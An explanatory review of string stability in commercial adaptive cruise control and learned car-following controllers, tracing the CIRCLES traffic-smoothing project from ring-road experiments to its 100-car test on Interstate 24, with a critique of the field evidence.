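Adaptive cruise control is the obvious place to look for the problem in real automated cars. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car followed set speed profiles and the test car followed it with cruise control on. Since the manufacturers' code is secret, the researchers fitted a simple formula to each car:

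acceleration = k₁·(gap − η − t_h·own speed) + k₂·(leader's speed − own speed)

Here t_h is the time gap, η the gap at standstill, and k₁ and k₂ the strengths of the two reactions. The car responds to the gap and the leader's speed from a fraction of a second earlier, and the researchers fitted this delay too. All seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and longest gap settings.

Seven identical cars, all at the shortest setting, then followed a computer-controlled leader. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off and returned control to the driver. The drop in speed grew from 6 mph to 25 mph along the line, or about 23% per car.

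In the notation used above, f_s is k₁, f_v is −k₁·t_h and f_r is k₂. For the model in the line test these are 0.052, −0.043 and 0.338, and the condition gives −0.073, so the car would be unstable even if it reacted instantly. The worst wave would grow by about 13% per car without a delay, but it grows by about 28% with the fitted delay of 0.95 seconds, so reaction time accounts for much of the growth. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, Makridis and colleagues later measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds in five cars from four manufacturers on a Swedish test track. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute these times to manufacturers' preference for comfortable, gentle responses.

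The fitted formula underestimated the slowdown. In simulation, the last car slowed to just under 15 metres per second (about 33 mph) and its cruise control stayed on. A formula fitted to one follower can therefore underestimate what happens in a line of real cars.

A string-unstable system does not amplify every disturbance. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) studied a single 2015 luxury electric car. Its fitted model was unstable, but they found that lines of moderate length could still damp some disturbances, which is what we would expect if only slow waves grow.

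Later tests mostly confirm the instability, but their results differ on how much the gap setting helps. Korbmacher and colleagues report that Ciuffo and colleagues found it in ten cars at a Hungarian proving ground. Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars almost 500 kilometres on public roads with cruise control and lane-centring on, and lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable to keep going safely. But in OpenACC, a public database of such experiments, long gap settings were associated with stable behaviour. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024), which reanalyses Swedish and Hungarian track data, finds less amplification at the longest setting but still classifies the commercial systems as unstable.

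In the same analysis, 87.5% of the estimates for manual driving were on the stable side. This need not conflict with the ring road result, because human drivers may be stable at one speed and density and unstable at another, as the Tennessee drivers are. It also means that replacing human drivers with cruise control could make waves worse. Gunter and colleagues had left open how cruise control compares with human driving.

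Electric cars may do better, since their motors respond almost at once and they can brake smoothly by recovering energy. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared electric and combustion cars in OpenACC, matching cases in which the leaders had driven alike. The electric cars kept shorter gaps and steadier speeds, and had over 85% fewer critical safety events. However, only 57 of the 326 followers had combustion engines, and because the researchers split every line into pairs of cars, the comparison does not show whether a wave shrinks along a line of ten electric cars.

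### Checking a neural network

The same theory applies to a learned policy, although its formula is a network with thousands of weights. The check that takes the least computation is to linearize the network. For each speed, one searches for the gap at which the network's acceleration is zero while the leader drives at the same speed. Backpropagation, which computes slopes during training, then gives the values of f_s, f_v and f_r at that point, which one can use to evaluate the condition.

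Linearizing the network alone works well when the network turns gap and speeds directly into an acceleration. It fails for the Tennessee cars because only their factory cruise control reacted to the gap. The network's f_s was zero, so its linearization would give almost no information about the car's stability.

Safety overrides can also turn a small slowdown into hard braking. Jang and colleagues fitted their earlier controller, which output an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s², with a rule that forces full braking at −3 m/s² when the gap falls below a threshold. If both cars drive at 10 metres per second, the threshold is 14.0 metres, and it rises to 14.6 metres when the leader slows by 0.1 metres per second. A policy that kept the 14.4-metre gap of the simulated humans would therefore brake fully after even that small a slowdown. Linearization at 14.4 metres would not reveal this, because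 the override is not active there. In the simulations, the learned cars kept gaps larger than 14.4 metres, which gave them room to absorb a slowdown.

A *frequency sweep* catches more because it includes the effects of delays and memory, and of the cruise control if the simulation includes it. The tester varies a simulated leader's speed in a regular wave, measures the follower's speed swing once it has settled, and repeats this for many wave periods. *Knowledge-data fusion dominated vehicle platoon dynamics modeling and analysis* (2025) computes |G| in a similar way for a learned model of a whole line of cars and finds values above 1 when traffic oscillates. This is a success for that model because it is meant to reproduce real traffic, including its waves.

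The size of a swing in speed matters as much as its period. A swing of 5 metres per second over 40 seconds needs an acceleration of at most 0.8 m/s², but over 10 seconds it needs 3.1 m/s², twice what Jang and colleagues' controller may use to speed up. A car that can brake harder than it can accelerate falls behind after every dip in speed. Gunter and colleagues saw this in their hybrid car, which slowed well but accelerated modestly and took a long time to close large gaps. A sweep with small swings doesn't reach these limits, so the tester has to repeat it with larger ones.

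A line of cars can pass a perfect sweep while a single dip in speed still deepens, which passengers would notice, because the sweep compares only the total energy of the swings. At a time gap of 2.1 seconds and a speed of 10 metres per second, the Tennessee drivers just meet the condition. But when the leader slows from 10 to 9 metres per second, the first follower loses about 2% more speed than the leader did. In *Experimental Implementation and Validation of Predictor-Based CACC for Vehicular Platoons* (2025), a simulated line of five cars passes the energy test and still shows small overshoots, though added sensor noise may account for some of them.

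The remaining check is to brake the lead car of a long line and record how much speed every car behind it loses. This test includes the effects of the limits and overrides and measures dips directly. The line needs to be long because growth of 1% per car adds up to only 7% over seven followers, which is easy to lose in noise. Gunter and colleagues needed only seven because their cars amplified so strongly. Jang and colleagues simulated 200 cars, in ten groups of one learned car and 19 human drivers, behind a leader that replayed a recorded drive and briefly came to a stop. The spread of speeds fell at each successive learned car, and none of the learned cars had to stop. This is good evidence that the line is stable, but only for that recorded drive, because a braking test covers only the disturbances the tester chooses.

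None of the three checks covers lane changes, because they all assume a single lane in which the cars stay in the same order. If a five-metre car cuts into the middle of a 14.4-metre gap, it leaves 4.7 metres on either side. At 10 metres per second, a car following the Intelligent Driver Model would respond to such a gap by braking at about 11 m/s², which is harder than most cars can brake even on dry asphalt. The theory assumes small deviations, so it doesn't predict what happens next. Knoop and colleagues had trouble holding their line together on public roads because surrounding drivers kept cutting in. Simulations can include lane changes, but the simulated drivers must then change lanes as real drivers do.

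### Training for stability

Checking a finished policy reveals a problem without solving it. Several recent projects put the stability condition into the training itself.

The most direct way to make a learned car-following model string stable is to add a penalty for instability during training. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) computes the slopes of a car-following network by backpropagation, evaluates the string stability condition at a set of steady states, and penalizes the lowest value, so that training improves the network where it is least stable. A second penalty, applied throughout the data, discourages reactions in the wrong direction, such as braking because the gap is larger. These penalties encourage stability but don't guarantee it, and the states between the sampled ones remain unchecked.

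*SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) penalizes amplification in predicted movements. For a ratio x between the swings of two cars, the penalty is

max(0, x − 1 − δ)²

where δ is a tolerance. The training applies it to neighbouring cars, to every longer stretch of the line, and to separate wave frequencies. The longer stretches are important. With a tolerance of 5%, say, every pair in a line could amplify by 4% without any penalty, and after 24 cars the wave would be 2.6 times as large. But this network only predicts where cars will go. If real traffic amplifies waves, the penalty pulls the predictions away from the truth, and no car drives any differently as a result.

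*Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees* (Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar, 2026) builds the stability guarantee into the controller's structure. A conventional controller, designed with the mathematics of string stability, does most of the driving. An estimator corrects for forces that the car's model leaves out, such as the effects of assuming the wrong mass. A small neural network then adds a further correction.

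The guarantee depends on keeping that correction small. Suppose the network's output is never more than γ_m times the size of its input, and the car turns any extra command into a deviation at most γ_d times as large. A disturbance that passes through both comes back multiplied by at most γ_m·γ_d. If this product is below 1, the disturbance dies out. The researchers derive a similar but stricter bound for a whole line, which does not depend on the number of cars. After training, they move the network's weights to the nearest values that satisfy the limit γ_m.

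Tests of the controller used three small vehicles of about 4 kg each, one leader and two followers, which exchanged data by Wi-Fi. With the network switched on, speed errors fell by about 30% in both followers, and spacing errors fell by 41% in the first follower and 12% in the second. These results show that the correction is useful, but two followers are far too few to reveal errors that grow slowly along a line, so the claim of string stability rests on the proof.

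The proof assumes that the car carries out every command exactly, with no limit on how hard it can accelerate or how quickly the force can change. Real cars reach such limits in hard braking, when a growing wave is most dangerous.

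## How was a policy trained on one car made to smooth traffic for a hundred?

The idea that one car could smooth the driving of the twenty or so around it comes from an experiment without machine learning. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the Japanese ring test with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre track, but a computer could take over the speed of one car. The other drivers were told to drive as in rush hour and to close any gap that opened in front of them. A wave formed within three minutes in all three runs.

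In a traffic wave, drivers speed up to catch the car ahead and then brake because it has slowed. A car that holds the wave's average speed covers the same distance in the same time, and the driver behind it has nothing to react to. It needs empty road in front, since the car ahead pulls away in the fast part of the wave and gets closer again in the slow part.

The hard part is finding the right average speed, and Stern and colleagues tried three ways to do it. In run A, observers chose the speed and a program called FollowerStopper held it, slowing only when the gap became too short. In run B, a trained human driver did the same job without automation. In run C, a program averaged the car's speed over the past 38 seconds, about one lap.

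| Run | Who controlled the car | Speed variation | Fuel per km | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | program, speed chosen by observers | −81% | −43% | +14% |
| B | trained human, speed chosen by observers | −50% | −22% | +10% |
| C | program, speed from its own average | −55% | −28% | −3% |

These figures compare the best stretch under control with the stretch just after the wave formed. The results are less impressive when compared with traffic before the wave. In run C, the ring carried 2,160 cars an hour before the wave and 1,711 under control, so the program calmed the wave but did not restore the original flow.

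The result of Run A also depended heavily on the chosen speed. At 7.5 metres per second the traffic was almost perfectly smooth. At 8 metres per second the controlled car was faster than the traffic, so it kept having to slow down, and the wave came back.

### A learned driver on the ring

*Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) connected a traffic simulator to reinforcement learning software so that a network could find such behaviour itself. The first task was a simulated ring with 22 cars, 21 of them driven by the Intelligent Driver Model. The network controlled the remaining car and observed its speed, the gap ahead and the difference in speed between it and the car in front. The reward was the average speed of all 22 cars, minus a penalty for acceleration.

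The learned car drove like the others for the first 75 seconds of every run, so that a wave had time to form. The researchers varied the length of the ring between 220 and 270 metres, because a policy trained at one density might work only at that density. The smaller of their two networks had two layers of three units each and 28 weights in total.

In this simulation, smooth traffic on a 260-metre ring would run at 4.82 metres per second, and the cars with learned policies came close to that. FollowerStopper reached 4.15 metres per second, the highest speed setting at which it still removed the waves. The learned policies also worked on rings of 210 and 290 metres, which were not used in training, and they did not need to be given a target speed.

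The learned controllers also left larger gaps than the hand-written ones did. Nothing in the reward discouraged large gaps, and on a single-lane ring no other car can cut into them. Wu and colleagues noted that smaller gaps would prevent opportunistic lane changes on a road with several lanes.

The simulated drivers were also more cautious than the real ones. In Stern and colleagues' best stretch, cars averaged about 7 metres per second with gaps of a little over 7 metres. Flow's simulated drivers would drive at only about 5 metres per second with the same gaps. A policy that is nearly optimal among these simulated drivers can therefore face quite different traffic on a real track.

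Flow also put several automated cars on one ring. Traffic averaged 3.70 metres per second with 3 of the 22 cars under learned control and 4.44 with 11, compared with about 3.5 for smooth human traffic. The extra speed came from automated cars following each other closely. But this was central control, with a single network receiving the positions and speeds of every vehicle on the ring, and it would be hard to repeat on a motorway.

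### Bringing Interstate 24 into the simulator

A single car can smooth traffic more easily on a ring than on a motorway. Every wave on the ring returns to the car, so it has another chance to damp the wave each lap, and averaging over one lap gives it the right speed. A motorway wave passes each car only once before moving on to the drivers behind.

The CIRCLES team first simulated a stretch of a California freeway, with several automated cars learning at once. According to Jang and colleagues, the team created traffic waves by setting a low speed limit at the far end. When 10% of the cars were automated, fuel consumption fell by 25%. A realistic simulation of Interstate 24 would have needed careful calibration of the road, the drivers and their lane changes, and would have run slowly with thousands of cars.

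In *Deploying Traffic Smoothing Cruise Controllers Learned from Trajectory Data*, Lichtle, Vinitsky and colleagues (2022) got around this by using recordings of real driving. An instrumented car recorded 772 kilometres of westbound driving on a 14.5-kilometre stretch of the highway. The lead car in the simulator described earlier follows these recorded speeds, so the automated car meets real traffic waves, although the drivers behind it are simulated.

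The instrumented car had also measured the vehicles in front of it, but the researchers did not use those vehicles as leaders. How often other drivers cut in and out ahead of a car depends on the gap it leaves. A car driven by the learned policy would leave different gaps, so replaying the recorded cut-ins would be wrong.

This first version had five simulated human drivers behind the automated car. Before the highway tests, the team had the real car follow an imaginary vehicle, so that a bad controller could not hit the car ahead. Then a human driver carried out the controller's commands and could refuse unsafe ones. In August 2021, four automated Toyotas and seven human-driven cars drove the highway in a line, and the learned controller was active for three runs on one morning. The automated cars kept a time gap of about three seconds, as they had in simulation. There was little congestion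 that day, so the trial tested whether the controller transfers to a real car but gave almost no evidence about whether it smooths traffic waves.

The training set-up that led to the 100-car test used 24 simulated human drivers behind the automated car. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) describe it in most detail in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained on only four recordings, cut into 50-second pieces, and kept six others for evaluation. They chose the four because they contained many waves, since free-flowing stretches would have slowed the learning without teaching the car anything about waves.

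The length of those pieces matters because the automated car's actions take time to affect the drivers behind it. A slow disturbance takes about 1.3 seconds to pass from one of these simulated drivers to the next, so it reaches the 24th driver after roughly 30 seconds. A 50-second run leaves about 20 seconds in which that driver's fuel use can reflect what the automated car did. In much shorter runs, most of the benefit would come after the end and not count toward the reward.

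In this set-up, the function PPO uses to predict future reward received extra information, such as the fuel burned so far and which recording was playing. This is harmless because the function is used only in training, not in the car. The researchers trained each variant four to eight times from different random starting points, since some runs got stuck with a poor policy.

### Five versions of the controller

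The goal was to reduce the fuel used by all the traffic. The most direct reward would be the total fuel economy, given only at the end, but a single reward after hundreds of decisions makes it hard for the network to learn which of them helped. Jang and colleagues therefore gave a reward at each step, and had to change how they calculated it several times.

*Version 1* penalized only the automated car's own fuel use and acceleration. The simulated cars crashed, because penalties accumulated at every step and a crash ended the run. Cars that kept driving opened very large gaps, which also lowered their modeled fuel use.

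*Version 2* added one point for every step, to reward continuing the run, and a penalty whenever the gap became too small or too large. The crashes and large gaps continued, possibly because the gap penalty was too large. The 2022 controller used a reward of the same form with a penalty of 2, so a step with a bad gap scored below −1, and ending the run could again score higher than continuing. Most version 2 networks made fuel economy worse, and any savings were limited to the automated car.

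The fuel term in *Version 3* covered the automated car and the 24 drivers behind it. The crashes stopped, and in simulation the whole group's fuel economy rose by 20% and the automated car's by 27%. The change in the fuel term was probably the main cause, but the team also lengthened the runs and gave the network the recent speeds of the car ahead, and they did not report the effect of each change separately.

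Lichtle and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in their 2022 paper, where a reward based on the car's own fuel use worked better than one that included the fuel use of its five followers. With five followers, smoothing the car's own drive may be nearly the same as helping the group. With 24, the two differ more, and the benefit to the group takes longer to appear. That would explain both findings, although nobody seems to have tested it.

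Version 3 had a new fault in that the cars kept the largest gap the override rules allowed, 120 metres at low speed. At 10 metres per second that is a time gap of 12 seconds, with room for about six other cars. A gap this large has no drawback in a single-lane simulator, because no other cars can cut in.

*Version 4* added a small penalty that grew with the gap, along with target speeds from the server. The gaps became reasonable and the group's gain in fuel economy rose to 23%. Lichtlé and colleagues give the weights for a controller of this type, in which the gap penalty depends on the time gap. They make it possible to compare the penalties:

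- Accelerating or braking at 1 m/s² costs 0.02 per step.
- A time gap of three seconds costs 0.015, and one of 12 seconds costs 0.06.
- Letting the gap go outside the allowed range, so that an override takes over, costs 0.6.

The penalty for an override is more than three times the 0.18 penalty for the hardest braking the network can request, 3 m/s². This was meant to teach the network to avoid overrides rather than rely on them to keep the gap in range.

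The team also trained the network with a smoothed fuel formula averaged over many vehicles, under which driving at a steady speed uses the least fuel. An accurate model of one car's fuel use has jumps at the gear changes, and a network trained on it could learn an uneven way of driving that saves fuel only in that model of car.

*Version 5* was deployed on the road because it could run on more cars. Versions 1 to 4 produced an acceleration, and the team could get only a few cars that accept one, but it could change the factory cruise control settings on nearly 100. The deployed network therefore adjusts only those settings. Its reward formula, given earlier, differs from version 4's mainly in replacing the penalty that grew with the gap with one for departing from the server's target speed. To train this network, the team also had to simulate the cruise control, using an approximate model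 of how the car responds to its settings.

### Room to absorb a wave

The networks learned to smooth waves because waves waste fuel, although none of the rewards includes a term for waves. Their method resembles that of the controllers on the ring. The learned car leaves a larger gap than a human would. When the car ahead brakes, the gap shrinks and the learned car slows only a little, and the gap grows again when the car ahead speeds up.

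Suppose the car ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 15 metres per second and 20 seconds at 5. If the follower held a steady 10, the gap would change by 100 metres in each half of the cycle. The override rules for the acceleration controller allow a gap of at most 120 metres at this speed, and they force braking below about 44 metres while the car ahead is doing 5. The gap can therefore vary by only 76 metres, so the follower has to vary its own speed by roughly 1 metre per second either way. At best, it reduces the wave from ±5 to about ±1 metre per second. A network is unlikely to do that well, because it has no advance information about how long the slow part will last.

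A policy trained on one car could serve for a hundred because the designers treated traffic as a series of identical units, each with one automated car and the 24 human drivers behind it, and trained the policy on a single unit. At a penetration rate of 4%, the units fit end to end. Each automated car absorbs part of a disturbance, the human drivers behind it enlarge what remains, and the next automated car, 25 places back, deals with the result. The automated cars do not need to coordinate for this to work. In the 200-car simulation described earlier, speeds became smoother at each automated car, and the automated cars farther back kept smaller average gaps because they had less left to absorb.

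The positions of the automated cars matter, however. The simulations spaced them evenly in one lane. If they were scattered at random over several lanes, some units would be much longer than 25 vehicles.

The gaps take up road space, which lowers throughput. If one car in 25 keeps a gap of three seconds instead of the usual 1.4 or so, throughput at 20 metres per second falls by about 4%. Lichtlé and colleagues measured a loss of 5% in their simulation with the most waves. Allowing a larger maximum gap saved more fuel and lowered throughput further.

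The longest gap setting on the cruise control corresponds to about 20 metres at 10 metres per second, far less than a large wave requires. To open a larger gap, the deployed policy has to set a speed below that of the traffic ahead, without a measurement of the resulting gap.

### The speed from the server

On the ring, the observers of run A gave the controlled car a target speed. On the highway, the Speed Planner does this automatically. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a variable speed limit applied through vehicles in the traffic instead of the conventional signs at fixed points.

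*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a two-level system in which a server combines general traffic data with reports from the controlled cars to calculate target speeds along the road. Each car fetches the newest target and sends back its own measurements for the next calculation.

The general traffic data is the three-minute-old commercial feed described earlier, which updates about once a minute. The planner turns the segment averages into a continuous curve of speed along the road, then smooths it so that the target speed at each point is a weighted average of the speeds around it. If three neighbouring segments run at 25, 10 and 25 metres per second, the target is below 25 before the jam and above 10 inside it. A car following these targets starts to slow before any brake lights are visible, so it has already opened a gap when it reaches the jam.

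Lichtlé and colleagues point out that simply driving at the target would not work, because the data are delayed and noisy. In the ring experiment, a setting 7% too high was enough to bring back the wave, which suggests that even small errors matter.

Two comparisons give an idea of what the server contributes, and in both a car on its own achieved about 85% of the benefit. In the recording with the most waves, Lichtlé and colleagues' controller improved fuel economy by 20% with the planner's data and by 17% without it. Jang and colleagues trained a separate controller to imitate a hand-designed expert that had access to traffic data from the whole road. Whenever the imitator reached a situation that the expert's examples did not cover, the expert was used to provide a new example. Using only its own sensors, the imitator saved 14.5% on average over ten scenarios, against the expert's 16.6%.

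Both of those controllers measured the gap to the car ahead, but the deployed one did not, so these figures may understate how much it depends on the server.

The planner was also meant to get more cars through bottlenecks by lowering the target speeds upstream, so that fewer cars arrived at once. The project page for *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* compares the automated cars to border collies that control how densely sheep crowd towards a gate.

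### Simulated results at 4%

Lichtlé and colleagues tested the acceleration controller on the six recordings it had not trained on, with 200 vehicles behind the lead car. The figures show the improvement in miles per gallon for all vehicles, compared with the same line driven entirely by simulated humans.

| Recording | 4% automated | 4%, with lane changes | 10% automated | 10%, with lane changes |
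|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free flow) | 4% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 9% | 7% | 15% | 14% |
| 4 | 9% | 9% | 15% | 13% |
| 5 | 17% | 8% | 23% | 16% |
| 6 (most waves) | 20% | 15% | 29% | 19% |

The gains are largest in the recordings with the most waves to remove, but those are also the recordings where lane changes reduce the gain most. In recording 5, with 4% of cars automated, lane changes halve the gain because cars move into the gaps that the automated cars need. Filling those gaps also raises throughput. Without lane changes, increasing the share of automated cars from 4% to 10% raises the average gain only from 11% to 17%.

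These results depend on the unstable driver settings the team chose, because a controller can improve traffic more among such drivers than among steadier ones.

Jang and colleagues tested the cruise control version on three kinds of traffic, again with 4% automated cars, and found that one network was not enough. The network they trained for congestion performed well in waves but reduced the average speed on an open road by 27%, from 72 to 52 mph. With a slightly different version of the Speed Planner, the reduction was 34%.

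The fuel term is a likely cause. Driving at 52 mph uses much less fuel than driving at 72, and the reward has no term for travellers' lost time. Only the penalty for departing from the target speed discourages driving too slowly, and here it was evidently too weak. The team trained a second network for high speeds, and the car switches to it above 60 mph.

| Traffic | Controller | Miles per gallon | Vehicles per hour | Average speed (mph) |
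|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | simulated humans | 33.6 | 525 | 11.6 |
| | low-speed network | 36.0 | 602 | 12.7 |
| | both, as deployed | 34.6 | 602 | 12.7 |
| Stop-and-go wave | simulated humans | 37.9 | 2,039 | 40.1 |
| | low-speed network | 46.5 | 2,080 | 39.5 |
| | both, as deployed | 46.0 | 2,073 | 39.3 |
| Free flow | simulated humans | 36.9 | 2,136 | 71.9 |
| | low-speed network | 49.2 | 2,187 | 52.1 |
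| | both, as deployed | 36.8 | 2,171 | 72.1 |

The combination fully repairs the free-flow result and keeps nearly all of the gain in waves, which is 21%. At the bottleneck, the fuel gain falls from 7% to 3%. In another run, on congested traffic recorded on Interstate 24, fuel economy improved by 9.1% and the stretches of standing traffic became shorter. The list of controller versions gives 23% for the same deployed design. The expected saving could therefore range from nothing to about a fifth or more, depending on how many waves there are.

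In free flow, the deployed controller's figures are identical to those of the high-speed network alone, which suggests that the automated cars never fell below 60 mph in that test. A car that drops below that speed, for example behind a slow lorry on an otherwise empty road, switches to the network that tends to drive slowly, and it might take a while to get back above 60. The free-flow test does not cover this case.

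The throughput gain at the bottleneck also deserves some caution. Three controllers with clearly different fuel figures all have exactly the same throughput there, 593.81 vehicles an hour. This suggests the measure is coarse, perhaps because it counts only a few cars, so that one or two more or fewer could change it noticeably.

Most of the fuel saving seems to come from keeping a larger gap and a steadier speed, which engineers can also program by hand, and learning adds a further gain in heavy waves. The team tested six variants of Microaccel, a controller developed without reinforcement learning, in the same simulations. In the stop-and-go wave, the best variant reached 44.6 miles per gallon, against 46.0 for the deployed networks. At the bottleneck, the best variant reached 35.0, slightly more than the networks' 34.6. With the other version of the planner, the networks had a larger lead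 in the wave, at 49.2 against Microaccel's 43.2, and Microaccel stayed slightly ahead at the bottleneck.

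## What did the test of 100 cars on a public highway show?

The CIRCLES team ran its test during the morning rush hour into Nashville, from Monday 14 to Friday 18 November 2022. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of 100 cars, mostly Nissans and a few Toyotas.

The team trained 170 drivers, of whom up to 100 were on the road at a time. Two thirds of them drove a loop of about 7.2 miles each way and were told to use lane 2 or 3. The others drove a loop of 6.6 miles each way in lane 4, the rightmost. The learned controller ran only on the westbound side, where the morning jams form.

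If between half and two thirds of the controlled cars were heading west at any moment, lanes 2, 3 and 4 each had one every 500 to 700 metres, with room for about 25 to 35 other cars in between at 10 metres per second. Lane 1 had none. According to Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, the team expected controlled cars to make up 1 to 3% of the traffic, compared with 4% in most of the simulations.

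The cars did not communicate with each other. A project note by Caltrans, California's transport department, mentions vehicle-to-vehicle communication, but Jang and colleagues state that the cars exchanged data only with the central server.

### Five mornings

| Day | Main fleet | Trial cars | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80+ Nissans on factory cruise control | 5 with the learned controller | server sent default target speeds or none; cars responded late; speed setting went to 59 mph at a full stop |
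| Tuesday | none, because of bad weather | 8 with the learned controller | none listed |
| Wednesday | 80+ Nissans with the learned controller | 10 with a newer version | server offline for about 10 minutes; software mistook some eastbound stretches for westbound |
| Thursday | 80+ Nissans with the learned controller | 10 with a fix for the server fault | server slow or silent |
| Friday | 100 Nissans with the learned controller | none | none listed |

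Some of the faults came from simple code around the network. The first version of the software checked whether a car was heading west by checking whether its latitude was rising. In standing traffic, small GPS errors could make the latitude appear to fall, and the controller then switched off in the jams it was meant to smooth. The final version compared the car's last ten positions with a map of the westbound road and used the majority result.

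The server fault was a problem of scale. By Thursday the Speed Planner's database query had become so slow that many requests got a late answer or none. One slow query could leave over 80 cars without fresh target speeds at the same time. The team then began running the query at regular intervals and sending every car the stored result, which was more than 100 times faster. The published schedule lists these faults but does not describe how the cars drove during them.

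Friday was therefore the only morning on which the whole fleet ran the system as designed.

### A highway under cameras

Most field tests record only the test vehicles, but this one also recorded the ordinary drivers around them. The team used I-24 MOTION, a permanent installation of 276 high-resolution cameras on tall roadside poles along 4.2 miles of the highway. Software tracks each vehicle from camera to camera and turns its path into a smooth, physically possible trajectory.

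The system recorded about 600,000 trajectories each morning between 6 and 10. One car could produce several trajectories, because bridges and the handover between cameras split its path into pieces, which averaged 311 metres and 18 seconds. The combined length of a morning's pieces equals about 28,000 complete drives through the camera zone, counting both directions. The average piece is shorter than the 40-second period of a stop-and-go wave, so most pieces do not show one driver's speed through a whole wave.

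Only about 1% of the data points belong to the controlled cars. Researchers can use the rest to look for effects on the traffic behind those cars.

### Calmer traffic behind the controlled cars

For each point recorded between 7 and 9 a.m. from Wednesday to Friday, Jang and colleagues calculated the distance to the nearest active controlled car ahead. They grouped the points by this distance into 50-metre intervals, each with more than 2.5 million points. Average speed, estimated fuel use and the variation in both were lowest close behind a controlled car and rose steadily with distance.

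A second comparison used data from Friday between 7 and 8 a.m. and looked at speed and acceleration together. The researchers kept only speeds below 23 metres per second (51 mph), to concentrate on congested traffic. They then calculated a single number for the spread of the points,

spread = var(speed) × var(acceleration) × (1 − r²)

where var is the variance and r the correlation between the two. It was 10.23 for cars up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for cars 300 to 600 metres behind.

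That is a reduction of 29%, but the formula multiplies two variances, so the difference looks larger than it is in everyday units. The square root, which is proportional to the area the points cover on a plot of speed against acceleration, is 16% smaller. Even if the whole difference were in speed, the standard deviation of speed close behind a controlled car would be only 16% lower.

Jang and colleagues also compared plots of Friday's and Tuesday's traffic. Tuesday was their example of a morning without controlled cars. That day the points formed two distinct clusters, at about 10 and 30 metres per second, which the researchers interpret as the slow and fast phases of traffic waves. On Friday the clusters were less distinct and the points covered a smaller area.

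### Explanations without any smoothing

The comparison between days is the weakest part of the evidence. Jang and colleagues say that traffic differs too much from day to day for such comparisons. The weather was bad on Tuesday, and eight trial cars were running the learned controller that morning. The fast cluster, at 30 metres per second (67 mph), could be free-flowing traffic. Jang and colleagues interpret a similar cluster in Friday's data that way.

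A later study of 40 weekday mornings on this road in 2024, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much less CO₂ cars would have emitted without the waves. The average reduction for a single morning ranged from 2.5% to 17.5%, so a difference between one Tuesday and one Friday is not surprising.

Comparing cars at different distances from a controlled car on the same mornings avoids the problem of weather, but those distances also depend on traffic speed. Thirty cars take up about 600 metres of lane at 10 metres per second and about 1.3 kilometres at 25 metres per second, so cars are closer to the nearest controlled car in slow traffic. The points close behind controlled cars therefore include more slow traffic than the points farther away.

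In the test, the average and standard deviation of speed both rose with distance from the controlled cars. This could happen even if the controlled cars had no effect, as long as a larger share of the points near them came from jams. Suppose traffic moved at about 8 metres per second in jams and 28 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 3 in both. If 80% of the points near controlled cars and 50% of those farther away came from jams, the average speed would be 12 metres per second nearby and 18 farther away, and the overall standard deviation would be 8.5 nearby and 10.4 farther away.

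Jang and colleagues attribute the lower speeds to the controlled cars, which drive more slowly to open a gap. But a driver 500 metres back who keeps going faster than the car at the front of the line will catch up with it, in about eight minutes if the difference is 1 metre per second. If the difference in speed lasts longer than that, either drivers catch up and change lanes to pass, or the near and far data points come from different traffic.

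Differences between lanes could also distort the comparison. Ji and colleagues report that waves on this road are usually less severe in the right-hand lanes than in the left-hand ones. Lane 1, the leftmost, had no controlled cars. If cars in lane 1 make up more of the distant points, distant traffic will look rougher even if the controllers have no effect.

The analysis also counts only controlled cars whose controller was active. In the Toyotas, a close cut-in or hard braking ahead could switch the controller off. If the same happened in the Nissans, the nearby group would be missing the roughest moments directly behind a controlled car.

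Another weakness of the fuel result is that the researchers' model estimates fuel use per second, which is lower for slower cars anyway. With the values that Ji and colleagues use for a typical passenger car, driving at a steady 10 metres per second takes about 2.3 kilowatts, and driving at 8 metres per second takes about 1.6, or 28% less. Over a kilometre, the slower car needs only about 10% less energy to overcome air and rolling resistance, and its engine runs 25% longer. Fuel per kilometre would be a much better measure of whether the controlled cars saved fuel.

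The Friday comparison mixes slow and fast traffic less because it excludes speeds above 23 metres per second. But it covers only one hour and a limited number of waves, and it still includes traffic ranging from standing jams to fairly quick driving.

A simple check would be to repeat the analysis with randomly chosen human-driven cars, from the same lanes and hours, in place of the controlled ones. If speed and fuel use also rise with distance behind these cars, the original pattern is not evidence of an effect from the controller. Otherwise, most of the objections above become much weaker.

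### One Toyota and one wave

Hayat and colleagues avoided several of these problems by comparing traffic ahead of a single controlled car with traffic behind it, in the same lane and at nearly the same time. The car, a Toyota RAV4, drove in lane 3 on the Wednesday of the test week. The researchers designed its controller by hand.

The controller calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest. The first keeps the car slow enough to stop safely even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The second moves the car towards a target speed. The Speed Planner provides this target, or if there is no connection, the controller uses the average speed of the car ahead over roughly one wave. The third responds to braking ahead with the gentlest braking that still avoids a collision.

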